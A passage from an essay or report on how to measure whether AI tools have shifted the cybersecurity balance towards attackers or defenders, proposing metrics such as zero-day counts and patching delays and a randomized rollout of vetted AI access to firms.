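The number of attacks isn't enough to show which side AI has helped. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* argues similarly that the number of deaths in conflict doesn't measure the balance between offence and defence in war. If losses from cybercrime stay level while companies double their spending on security, the balance has shifted towards attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a rise in reported attacks may reflect better detection rather than more attacks.

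The number of zero-days that attackers use would be more informative. If defenders are getting ahead, that number should eventually fall. Mosk found no such fall for the Glasswing firms' products, but it was too early to expect one, because attackers had already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September by the time of the launch.

Researchers would also need to know how long the slowest users take to install patches. Surveys of internet-facing servers could help them estimate this delay, which can't be worked out from a vendor's release date alone. Researchers could also check how often defenders had already listed the flaws that captured attack tools exploit. A large overlap would suggest that the two sides find the same flaws, which favours defence in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

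Developers could produce better evidence when they expand vetted access. Mosk had to compare mostly American firms with Chinese ones because Anthropic had chosen its partners. If a developer has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could randomly choose which to admit first, then compare how quickly those firms and the ones still waiting find flaws and install patches. Successful break-ins might be too rare to show a difference, but a large change in patching times would be much easier to detect.
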